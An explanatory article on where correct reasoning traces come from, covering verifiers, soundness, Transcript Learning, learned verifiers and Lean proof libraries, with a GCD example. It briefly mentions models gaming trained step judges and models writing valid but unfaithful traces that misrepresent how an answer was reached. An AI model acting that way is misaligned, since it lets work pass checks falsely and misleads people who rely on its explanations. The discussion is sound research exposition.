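# Where correct reasoning traces come from when models are trained to justify their answers

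## What is a reasoning trace, and what makes one correct?

A language model is a program that extends a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers can train such a model to justify its answers by writing a proof, a derivation or ordinary working along with the result. Researchers call these written steps a reasoning trace, or trace. The verifier is whatever decides whether to accept the trace or the answer. It may be a program that checks formal proofs, an answer key, a second trained model or a person, and the choice matters a good deal.

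Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the term "reasoning trace" likens the text to human thought without evidence, and they prefer the neutral "derivational trace". The word "trace" alone refers only to the text, whatever part it played in producing the answer.

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many test questions. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) contrasts this with the position of someone who has one question and one answer. Even if the model is right 99% of the time, this person can't tell from the average whether their answer is among the 1% that are wrong. A justification is useful because a proof the person can check would show whether that particular answer is correct.

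### A proof small enough to check by hand

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains small models on problems of this kind. In its proof system, the proof is a pair of integers, here (4, −5). The verifier computes 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 and confirms that the result is 18. It then checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198 without a remainder.

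These two checks are enough. The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, which is 18, and cannot be greater than 18.

Both checks are necessary. Suppose a model outputs 36 as the GCD, with the pair (8, −10). The sum is correct, since 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198. If the model outputs 6 instead, that divides both numbers, but no pair of integers can produce it, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

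Finding the pair takes more work than checking it. Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 × 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 × 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 × 18

The last nonzero remainder is the GCD. Substituting backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so the pair is (4, −5). But the verifier also accepts (−7, 9), because −1764 + 1782 = 18. Adding 11 to the first number and subtracting 14 from the second never changes the sum, because 11 × 252 = 14 × 198 = 2772. This problem therefore has infinitely many accepted traces.

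Amit and colleagues take two guarantees from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a cheap verifier of some claim. *Completeness* means that some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer to every problem. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects wrong answers, except with a small stated probability, whatever argument the prover offers. In symbols, if $y$ is a wrong answer to problem $x$, then for every prover $P$

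$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P \text{ on } x] \le s,$$

where $s$ is the soundness error. The bound covers provers with unlimited computing power who have read the verifier's code. For the GCD verifier $s$ is exactly zero, by the argument above, and completeness holds because Euclid's algorithm always finds a suitable pair.

The definition also requires the verifier to do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise the verifier could solve the problem itself. Here the verifier needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

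A *final-answer check*, which compares the answer with a key and ignores the steps, can also be sound. If the key is right, it rejects every wrong answer. Unlike the GCD verifier, it needs a key, so developers who have one can use it in training, but a person with a new question and no key can't.

### How training uses traces and verifiers

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on finished examples, in which the model learns to reproduce them token by token. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe it as maximising the log-likelihood of the target tokens given the input. For a problem $x$ and a trace with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training lowers the loss

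$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

This is the same loss as in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses and not questions. The formula includes no verifier, so if the training example is (4, −5), shifting probability from it to (−7, 9) raises the loss exactly as much as shifting the same amount to (4, −4), although (−7, 9) is a proof and (4, −4) is a mistake.

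*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs problems and a verifier, but no finished traces. In *ReSyn*'s (2026) version, the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, the verifier returns 1 for each solution it accepts and 0 for the rest, and the model's parameters are updated to make the accepted solutions more likely. Under this scheme, (4, −5) and (−7, 9) earn the same reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of models with an openly published training recipe, but the idea is older. Uesato and colleagues had already trained on model-written traces that reached the right answer. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. RLVR needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Lambert points out that a problem gives no signal if the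 model always or never solves it, and many developers keep only problems that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Both methods leave open what the feedback is about. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final result, *process supervision* on each step. Consider a trace with a slip in it:

- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 × 54 + 18
- 54 = 3 × 18, so the GCD is 18

The second line is false. Three times 54 is 162, which leaves 36, not 18. But the error happens to lead to the right answer, so outcome supervision based on an answer key would reward the whole trace. Process supervision would mark the second line as wrong.

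Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. They asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in each solution, meaning a step that contains something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were ambiguous, for instance technically valid but a poor suggestion. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores traces. When the answer is wrong, both kinds of supervision show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is. When the answer is right, the two should agree unless the trace reached it by incorrect reasoning, which Lightman and colleagues call a false positive.

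Step feedback is hard to get. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. It proposes rewarding a model only for judging outcomes correctly, expecting the model to learn to judge steps in the process. This relies on the assumption that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which fails for the slip above if "outcome" means a matching final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes trained step judges in general because they predict whether a step is right without checking it, so the model being trained can game them. It proposes programmed checks on the steps instead, which are possible only where someone can write down what a step must satisfy.

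### Right, accepted, valid, faithful

People often confuse four properties of a reasoning trace: its answer is right, the verifier accepts it, it is valid, and it is faithful. The GCD problem is small enough to show how they differ.

A model can give the right answer without an accepted trace. If it answers 18 and offers (4, −4), the sum is 1008 − 792 = 216, not 18, so the verifier rejects a correct answer. This is common in practice; one model that Amit and colleagues trained gave the right GCD for 98.8% of test inputs but proved it for only 60.3%. An accepted trace with a wrong answer is possible only if the verifier is unsound. For example, a verifier that didn't check whether the answer divides both inputs would accept 36 with the pair (8, −10).

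A trace is valid when its steps follow from the problem and lead to its answer. The trace with the slip is invalid, but a final-answer check accepts it. The perfectly sound GCD verifier can also accept an answer that follows an invalid trace. Amit and colleagues trained some of their models to write intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm before the pair, but a simple program removed those steps before the verifier saw the output. A model could write the false equation 198 = 3 × 54 + 18 in its working, finish with (4, −5), and pass, because soundness applies only to what the verifier receives. A valid trace can also fail. For example, a rule that looks for 18 inside the box would reject a flawless derivation that ends in "eighteen" outside it.

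**A valid trace that is not faithful.** A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation by which the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has met 252 and 198 many times in its training data, retrieves 18 from memory, and then writes out Euclid's algorithm without a flaw. Every line is valid and none of them produced the answer. The order of the text can matter here. In the format that Amit and colleagues used, the answer comes before the coefficients, so the written coefficients cannot have helped to produce it, whatever the network computed internally. A trace can be faithful and invalid, too. Imagine a model that adds up the digits of each number and gives the larger sum: 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, 1 + 9 + 8 = 18. If it writes this down, the account is honest, the method is worthless, and the answer is right by luck. (For 12 and 18 the same method gives 9, and the GCD is 6.)

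Validity is easier to test than faithfulness, because the tester needs only the problem and the text of the trace, while testing faithfulness requires evidence about the model itself. Even so, Kambhampati and colleagues observe that few evaluations of reasoning models check anything before the final answer, partly because the traces run to pages of loose prose in which it is hard to tell what would count as an error.

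A trace can be convincing without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model was right. For example, the trace with the slip looks like Euclid's algorithm, and a reader has to multiply 3 by 54 to see that it isn't.

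Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who don't already understand how the model reached its prediction can only report whether the explanation persuades them, and anyone who did understand would not need it. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

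They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that existing tests rely on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

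How much this matters depends on what the trace is for. Someone who only wants the GCD can accept (4, −5) from a model that guessed it. Someone who reads the working to predict how the model will handle the next pair of numbers needs the working to be faithful. A student who wants to learn the method needs the working to be valid.

### Five sources of traces

Developers can get training examples of good traces from five sources. Mathematicians have built libraries of formal proofs, such as Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A program can generate a problem and its proof, such as by running Euclid's algorithm on random pairs of numbers and recording the coefficients. The model can write many traces itself, and developers keep those that pass a check. A stronger model can write traces for training a weaker one, which is called distillation.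 Finally, people can write solutions by hand or label the steps of solutions a model has written.

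## Why does a model need examples of accepted proofs, and what does imitating them guarantee?

A sound verifier protects a user against wrong answers from any model, but it does not make a model able to prove its right ones. Amit and colleagues measure that ability separately and call it *verifiability*. It is the probability that the verifier accepts when the problem $x$ comes from a fixed distribution $\mu$ and the model $P_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, supplies both the answer and the proof:

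$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P_\theta \text{ on } x].$$

A model is *self-proving* to degree $b$ if its verifiability is at least $b$. Verifiability is an average over the problem distribution $\mu$, unlike soundness, which holds for every problem. A model that proves nearly all its GCD answers for numbers up to 10,000 may therefore prove none for larger numbers.

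High verifiability implies high accuracy. When the verifier accepts, either the answer is right, or it is wrong and the proof fooled the verifier, which happens with probability at most $s$, the soundness error. So

$$b \le \Pr[\text{accept}] \le \Pr[\text{right}] + s, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Pr[\text{right}] \ge b - s.$$

With $b = 0.90$ and $s = 0.01$, the model is right at least 89% of the time. The bound can be loose. The GCD verifier has $s = 0$, yet the model that proved only 60.3% of its answers was right 98.8% of the time. But a developer can measure verifiability without an answer key, by running the verifier on fresh problems and counting the acceptances, and so get a lower bound on accuracy.

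### Why reinforcement alone stalls

To raise verifiability, developers must change the model's parameters in a direction that makes acceptance more likely. They cannot find that direction by differentiating the verifier's decision, because the verifier is an arbitrary program. The verifier also returns only a single bit at the end, which doesn't show where a failed proof went wrong. Amit and colleagues propose *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) to work around this. In RLVF, the model also replies to any queries from the verifier. The parameters change only if the verifier accepts the finished exchange, and the change makes the tokens that the model wrote more likely. Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of RLVF with an added penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point.

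On average, this update points exactly along the gradient of verifiability. Verifiability is the sum of the probabilities $p$ of all accepted exchanges, so each accepted exchange contributes $\nabla p = p \cdot \nabla \log p$ to the gradient. Sampling from the model supplies the factor $p$, and the parameter change supplies $\nabla \log p$.

As with RLVR, a model does not change if the verifier never accepts its proofs. Suppose a model already computes the GCD of 252 and 198 correctly as 18, but picks each coefficient at random from the integers between −50 and 50. The verifier accepts seven of the 10,201 possible pairs, so the model succeeds about once in 1,460 attempts, even though the problem is easy and the proof is just two small numbers. Random guessing quickly becomes hopeless for longer proofs.

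Amit and colleagues therefore require a starting model whose verifiability is well above zero, and suggest getting one by first training on examples of accepted proofs. People also tend to do this in practice, according to *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, Zhao and Kang's (2026) notes on the continuation of Paradise's lecture.

### Transcript Learning

A *transcript* records the answer, the verifier's queries and the model's replies from one exchange. The GCD verifier makes no queries, so its transcript is just the answer, 18, followed by the pair (4, −5). *Transcript Learning* needs an *honest transcript generator*, which is any source whose transcripts the verifier always accepts. It could be an honest prover or an archive collected in advance.

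For each problem and honest transcript $\pi^*$, the algorithm goes through the tokens that the prover wrote and skips the verifier's queries. At the $i$-th such token it computes $\alpha_i$, the probability that the model gives this token after everything before it, and $d_i = \nabla_\theta \log \alpha_i$, the direction that raises this probability fastest. Then it updates the parameters with learning rate $\lambda$:

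$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda \Big(\prod_i \alpha_i\Big) \sum_i d_i.$$

The product is the probability that the model would reproduce the prover's side of the transcript in full. Its average over problems and transcripts is the *agreement*, $A(\theta) = \Pr[\pi = \pi^*]$, where $\pi$ is the model's transcript for the same problem and verifier queries. The verifier accepts every $\pi^*$, so it accepts whenever the two transcripts match. Therefore $A(\theta) \le \mathrm{ver}(\theta)$, and raising agreement raises a lower bound on verifiability. The update raises agreement because its average is exactly $\nabla A(\theta)$. This follows because the gradient of a product equals the product times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of $\prod_i \alpha_i$ is a sum.

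Ordinary supervised fine-tuning follows $\sum_i d_i$ and leaves out the product. The difference is large early in training. If a model gives each token of a 20-token proof a probability of 1/10, the product is $10^{-20}$, and Transcript Learning barely changes the parameters. Implemented as written, it can therefore also stall when the initial model is poor. Because the two updates differ, a guarantee for Transcript Learning does not automatically apply to fine-tuning.

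### What the convergence theorem assumes

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning succeeds under four assumptions:

- The agreement $A(\theta)$ is concave in $\theta$, so that it has no local peaks to trap the search.
- The gradient of the model's log-probabilities never exceeds some length $B_1$.
- The prover sends at most $C$ tokens in all.
- Some parameters $\theta^*$ of length less than $B_2$ achieve $A(\theta^*) \ge 1 - \varepsilon/2$.

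Then training on $N \ge 4C^2B_1^2B_2^2/\varepsilon^2$ transcripts and averaging the parameters over all steps gives an expected verifiability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A standard result on gradient ascent implies that the expected agreement of the averaged parameters falls short of $A(\theta^*)$ by at most $CB_1B_2/\sqrt{N}$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ for this $N$. Expected agreement is then at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and expected verifiability is at least as high. Halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling the length of the proofs quadruples this bound on the number of transcripts.

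Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity fails for neural networks in general. It cannot hold over the whole parameter space of any model that training could improve. Agreement is a probability, so it never drops below 0, and a function that is concave everywhere and bounded below is constant, which would leave training nothing to improve. At best, the assumption holds in the region that training passes through.

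The last assumption is easy to misread because the informal theorem in the main text requires parameters with high *verifiability*, while the full statement in the appendix requires high *agreement*. The proof uses agreement, as do Zhao and Kang. The difference matters when a problem has more than one accepted proof.

### When many proofs are right

Suppose each problem has $K$ accepted proofs and the generator picks one uniformly at random. A perfect prover that picks the same way always writes an accepted proof, so its verifiability is 1. But two independent picks match only one time in $K$, so its agreement is $1/K$. A model that writes proof $k$ with probability $p_k$ has agreement $\sum_k p_k/K$, which is at most $1/K$, so no model can do better. With two equally likely proofs, agreement cannot exceed 1/2. The assumption then fails for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, and the theorem gives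 no guarantee, even though a perfect prover exists.

A developer who runs the honest prover can avoid this by fixing its random choices, so that each problem gets one standard proof. Amit and colleagues' GCD data have one proof per problem because the extended Euclidean algorithm always returns the same pair for the same input. Proofs collected from many people are not standardised this way.

Imitation may still work even though the failed assumption removes a guarantee. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation more directly. The learner sees questions, each paired with one of possibly millions of correct answers, and must give any correct answer to new questions. If the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a known set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the learner can pick the policy that makes the observed answers most likely. This is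 maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning, and after $m$ examples its error is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/m$. But how particular people choose among correct proofs may be far more complicated than the rule for what counts as correct, so the paper assumes only that this rule belongs to a known set $R$.

Under this weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail with any amount of data. In one example, there is a single question and two candidate rules for which answers to accept. The true rule accepts 101 answers and the false rule accepts 100. Only one answer satisfies both, and the demonstrator always gives it. Each rule has a candidate model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers that rule accepts. The false rule's model gives each demonstration probability 1/100 and the true rule's model gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule's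 model, which answers correctly only 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero with only two rules. These are worst cases for particular families of models, and they do not show that fine-tuned language models fail this way.

Joshi and colleagues also give a learner that succeeds. It starts every rule in $R$ with a weight of 1 and chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. After each demonstration, it deletes the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's own answer.

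The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. But the true rule's weight doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total $|R|$, so $M \le \log_2|R|$. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which of its answers were wrong. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information, but this method of extracting it is impractical for neural networks. If the rules are all possible settings of a network with $n$ 32-bit parameters, the learner has to keep up to $2^{32n}$ weights.

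Real demonstrators also make mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers and a demonstrator who gives the right one with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$. A learner that may give only one answer has to detect this small bias to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's accuracy, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A learner that may give two answers, and succeeds if either is right, can simply return both. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, in general, allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case requirement from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. Someone must still pick out the right answer, and a sound verifier can do that if each answer comes with a proof.

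### The GCD experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

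Accuracy stays near 99% throughout, so the differences are almost entirely in the ability to prove. The paper's figures for reinforcement do not quite agree with each other. The table shows verifiability rising from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text gives a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a caption puts the starting point at 48%. The end point is fairly clear, but the gain could be between 18 and 39 percentage points. Reinforcement was also slow, taking four million iterations over a month and four days on one graphics processor. The runs that compared different numbers of intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

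The intermediate steps are the first $T$ steps of Euclid's algorithm. A model that had learned only to carry out those steps could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within $T$ steps. Amit and colleagues estimated how common such pairs are, and at every value of $T$ they tried, the model proved more answers than it could have with those steps alone.

The base used to write numbers also had a small effect. Across 68 bases, verifiability was a few percentage points higher in those with more distinct prime factors. The main experiments used base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7.

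### When an honest prover can supply the transcripts

Euclid's algorithm is fast, so generating transcripts for the GCD takes very little computation. In general, though, completeness guarantees only that an honest prover exists, and that prover may need unlimited computing power. Amit and colleagues point to *doubly efficient* interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Theorists have built them for problems that parallelise very well and for problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with little memory. For these, a developer can run the prover on sample problems and record what it writes, provided the samples resemble the problems users will later ask. Where the honest prover is too slow, a developer can sometimes construct the proof first and derive the problem from it, though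 this biases the choice of problems.

Zhao and Kang argue that training a model can be worthwhile even when an efficient prover exists, because running the model may take less computation. The model needs to handle only the problems that $\mu$ produces, while the honest prover must handle every possible problem, including the hardest. This advantage hardly applies to the GCD, where Euclid's algorithm is already fast, so the experiment tests the method and has no practical use of its own.

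### Learning the verifier from correct traces

Everything above assumes a hand-written verifier. Nobody has such a program for mathematics in ordinary language, so a developer might try to learn one from examples. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples this takes when the right verifier belongs to a finite set $H$ of candidates.

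About $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta})$ traces are enough to train a verifier if an expert has labelled each one as correct or marked its first faulty step. Here $H$ is the set of candidate verifiers, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $\delta$ is the chance that training fails to reach that rate. The guarantee covers only traces from the same distribution as the training traces. If a model rewrites step 5 because the verifier rejected it, the new trace comes from a different distribution. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stricter goal, a verifier that on most problems accepts no faulty trace at all.

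The number of training problems needed for the stricter goal depends on how many correct traces each problem has. If there are only a few and the learner sees them all, the same formula holds. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, it gives about 200 problems for a thousand candidates and about 340 for a million. Any step that departs from the known traces counts as an error, so the learner needs no separate examples of errors. However, the verifier also rejects any valid proof that the reference solver did not produce.

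If the learner sees just one random correct trace per problem, the number of examples it needs to learn to check traces can grow in proportion to $|H|$, even when correct traces are easy to write. Suppose a single problem has 1,000 equally large groups of possible traces, all correct except for one unknown group, and one candidate verifier for each group that might be faulty. Each correct trace shows only that its own group is not the faulty one, so after 100 traces at least 900 groups could still be faulty. A verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept traces from about 400 of those groups, so it has at least about a 44% chance of accepting a faulty one. Writing a correct trace for the same problem is trivial, since a random one is correct 99.9% of the time.

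Some sets of candidates are exceptions. Suppose a trace is correct exactly when it uses only permitted axioms, and the learner must find out which of $n$ axioms are permitted. There are then $2^n$ candidates, but on the order of $n$ traces suffice.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that even transcripts from a perfect verifier can be poor training data for a learned verifier. In the paper's setting, a model proposes one step at a time, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model tries again. Without a verifier, a model with an even chance of getting each step right may complete a correct ten-step trace only about once in 1,000 attempts, but a good verifier lets it retry each step until it succeeds.

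Suppose the developer trains the verifier on $m$ transcripts in which a perfect verifier judged the steps. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so no transcript shows what the model does after a correct step is rejected. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that, after such a rejection, proposes a particular wrong step at least half the time, and the training data almost certainly do not contain that step. They prove that any verifier learned from these transcripts either rejects a correct step with a probability of at least 3/64, however large $m$ is, or accepts a wrong step with a probability of order $d/m$, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how varied the candidate verifiers are. If the verifier instead judges the steps itself during training and an expert corrects it, the probability of accepting a wrong step falls to about $1/m$, and the probability of rejecting a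 correct one to about $d/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof uses an artificial model and concerns training a verifier, so it does not show that a prover trained on accepted proofs has the same weakness. Balcan and colleagues note earlier work in which imitation matched interactive training under suitable assumptions. That work counted all errors together, while the new gap appears when wrongful acceptances count separately from wrongful rejections. Interactive training can run without an expert available during training if each problem has only a few correct traces and the developer has all of them, because a program can then label each step the model proposes by looking it up in those traces.

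## What do libraries of formal proofs supply, and what do they leave out?

Proofs written in Lean don't need a learned verifier, because Lean has its own proof checker. Apart from rare bugs, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A library of Lean proofs is therefore a ready-made collection of valid reasoning traces.

The proof that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 relied on the fact that every common divisor of the two numbers also divides 18. In Lean, this takes a statement and three lines of proof:

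```lean
theorem divides_18 (d : ℤ) (h₁ : d ∣ 252) (h₂ : d ∣ 198) : d ∣ 18 := by
  have h : d ∣ 4 * 252 - 5 * 198 := dvd_sub (h₁.mul_left 4) (h₂.mul_left 5)
  norm_num at h
  exact h
```

The statement assumes that an integer d divides 252 (assumption h₁) and 198 (h₂), and concludes that d divides 18. The three lines below it are *tactics*, commands that change what remains to prove. The `have` tactic adds the fact that d divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, using library theorems about multiples and differences. Then `norm_num` does the arithmetic to get that d divides 18, and `exact` finishes the proof because this fact matches the goal.

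Before each tactic, Lean can display the *proof state*, a list of the available facts and the open goals. Developers pair each state with the tactic that the author used next, so this proof gives three training examples:

| Available facts (the goal is always d ∣ 18) | Next tactic | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | `have h : …` | 3 |
| h₁, h₂, and h : d ∣ 4 * 252 − 5 * 198 | `norm_num at h` | 2 |
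| h₁, h₂, and h : d ∣ 18 | `exact h` | 1 |

A model trained on many such pairs learns to propose tactics for new states. Lean can run each proposal immediately, so a search program can drop the ones that fail and continue from the others.

### From Mathlib to training examples

*Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (Gießing, Satpute and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathlib had 257,563 theorems and 124,377 definitions in about 2.2 million lines of code on 9 February 2026. Turning its proofs into state–tactic pairs is harder than the example suggests. A proof by induction, for instance, has two goals that a search program could tackle separately, but Lean treats the whole proof as one sequence of tactics. Authors of proofs also pack several steps into one line.

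In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a tool that identifies which goals each tactic affects and splits compound tactics into single steps. It separates goals into branches unless they share a value that the proof has not yet fixed. It then reruns every resulting tree from the start and discards those that fail. The dataset, LeanTree, contains 92,927 proof trees with about 287,000 steps and records each step's distance from the end of the proof.

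LeanTree leaves out 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs because it could not verify the converted versions. This implies that Mathlib has only about 103,000 tactic proofs. Most of its other theorems presumably have proofs written as a single expression, which Lean also allows and which contains no tactics to extract.

### What a finished proof leaves out

Somebody found the numbers 4 and 5 in the example with Euclid's algorithm or by trial and error, but the proof is valid without a record of that work, so it gives no reason for its one inventive step. Kripner and Straka describe human-written Lean proofs in general as compact and polished, because the people who write them want them to be easy to read, maintain and build on. Splitting a compact proof into small steps makes it easier to imitate, but it cannot recover why the writer chose those steps.

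Libraries also leave out failed attempts. A finished proof doesn't show the tactics that Lean rejected or the promising approaches that the author gave up. This may do little harm to a model that only proposes tactics, since Lean filters its proposals. It is a bigger problem for a *critic*, a model that estimates how far a state is from a finished proof, because a critic trained only on successful proofs has no examples of dead ends.

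Proof searches are much messier than the proofs in a library. In one representative NanoProof run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the search was already trying to prove. Kripner and Straka's program also removed redundant steps from 59% of the finished proofs that were longer than one tactic.

Proofs found by search can be messy even when Lean accepts them. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof solved an integral problem from the 2016 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Its proof, published in a supplement to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), considers two cases, depending on whether the set of real numbers is empty. The step is valid but pointless, and a human author would probably have deleted it. A model trained on library proofs therefore also learns something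 about which valid steps are worth taking, which Lean does not check.

### How much new Lean code AI systems write

There seems to be no published count of how much of Mathlib AI systems have written. Outside Mathlib, they now write far more Lean code than the library contains. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. AI agents directed by mathematicians and engineers completed it in 24 days, building on existing formalisations. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), the formalisation has about 43.1 million lines, roughly 20 times as many as Mathlib had in February. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with about 14 million lines.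 Line counts are a crude measure, since AI-written proofs may be much longer than they need to be.

The number of new public code repositories that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month in January 2024 to almost 3,000 a month in September 2026. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* attributes part of the 2026 rise to coding agents.

Mathlib grows more slowly because human maintainers review each contribution. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes a growing backlog of proposed additions, caused partly by AI tools. One response is to send AI-written material to a separate library. *Lean Pool* (2026) presents such an archive, which accepts both human-written and AI-written projects. AI agents maintain it, and a language model reviews submissions.

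Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it hastily and badly would probably cause lasting damage. For training, the new archives offer far more valid steps than Mathlib, but less human judgement went into choosing which definitions and theorems to include. Their statements may also need checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before trusting AI-written Lean and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

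### Mathematics outside Mathlib's definitions

Mathlib's definitions are often very general. For example, it defines limits using abstract objects called filters, while introductory textbooks usually use ε and δ. A model trained on Mathlib may learn to work with these definitions without learning to reason from unfamiliar ones.

Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, tested this with 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch. Each exercise has two versions, one using Tao's definitions, which are included in the prompt, and one using Mathlib's. Specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise and general models had 8. An exercise counted as solved if Lean accepted any attempt.

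| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.00% | 54.67% | 16.67 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.33% | 69.33% | 28.00 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.33% | 70.67% | 33.33 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.00% | 50.00% | 28.00 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.33% | 72.67% | 23.33 |
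| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.00% | 64.67% | 12.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.00% | 60.67% | 14.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.33% | 70.00% | 22.67 |

The specialised provers' average success rate drops by about 26 percentage points, from 63.5% to 37.6%, while the general models' rate drops by about 17 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the specialised provers are better within Mathlib and the general models are better at using new definitions. The comparison within Mathlib favours the specialised provers, however, because the general models had a sixteenth as many attempts.

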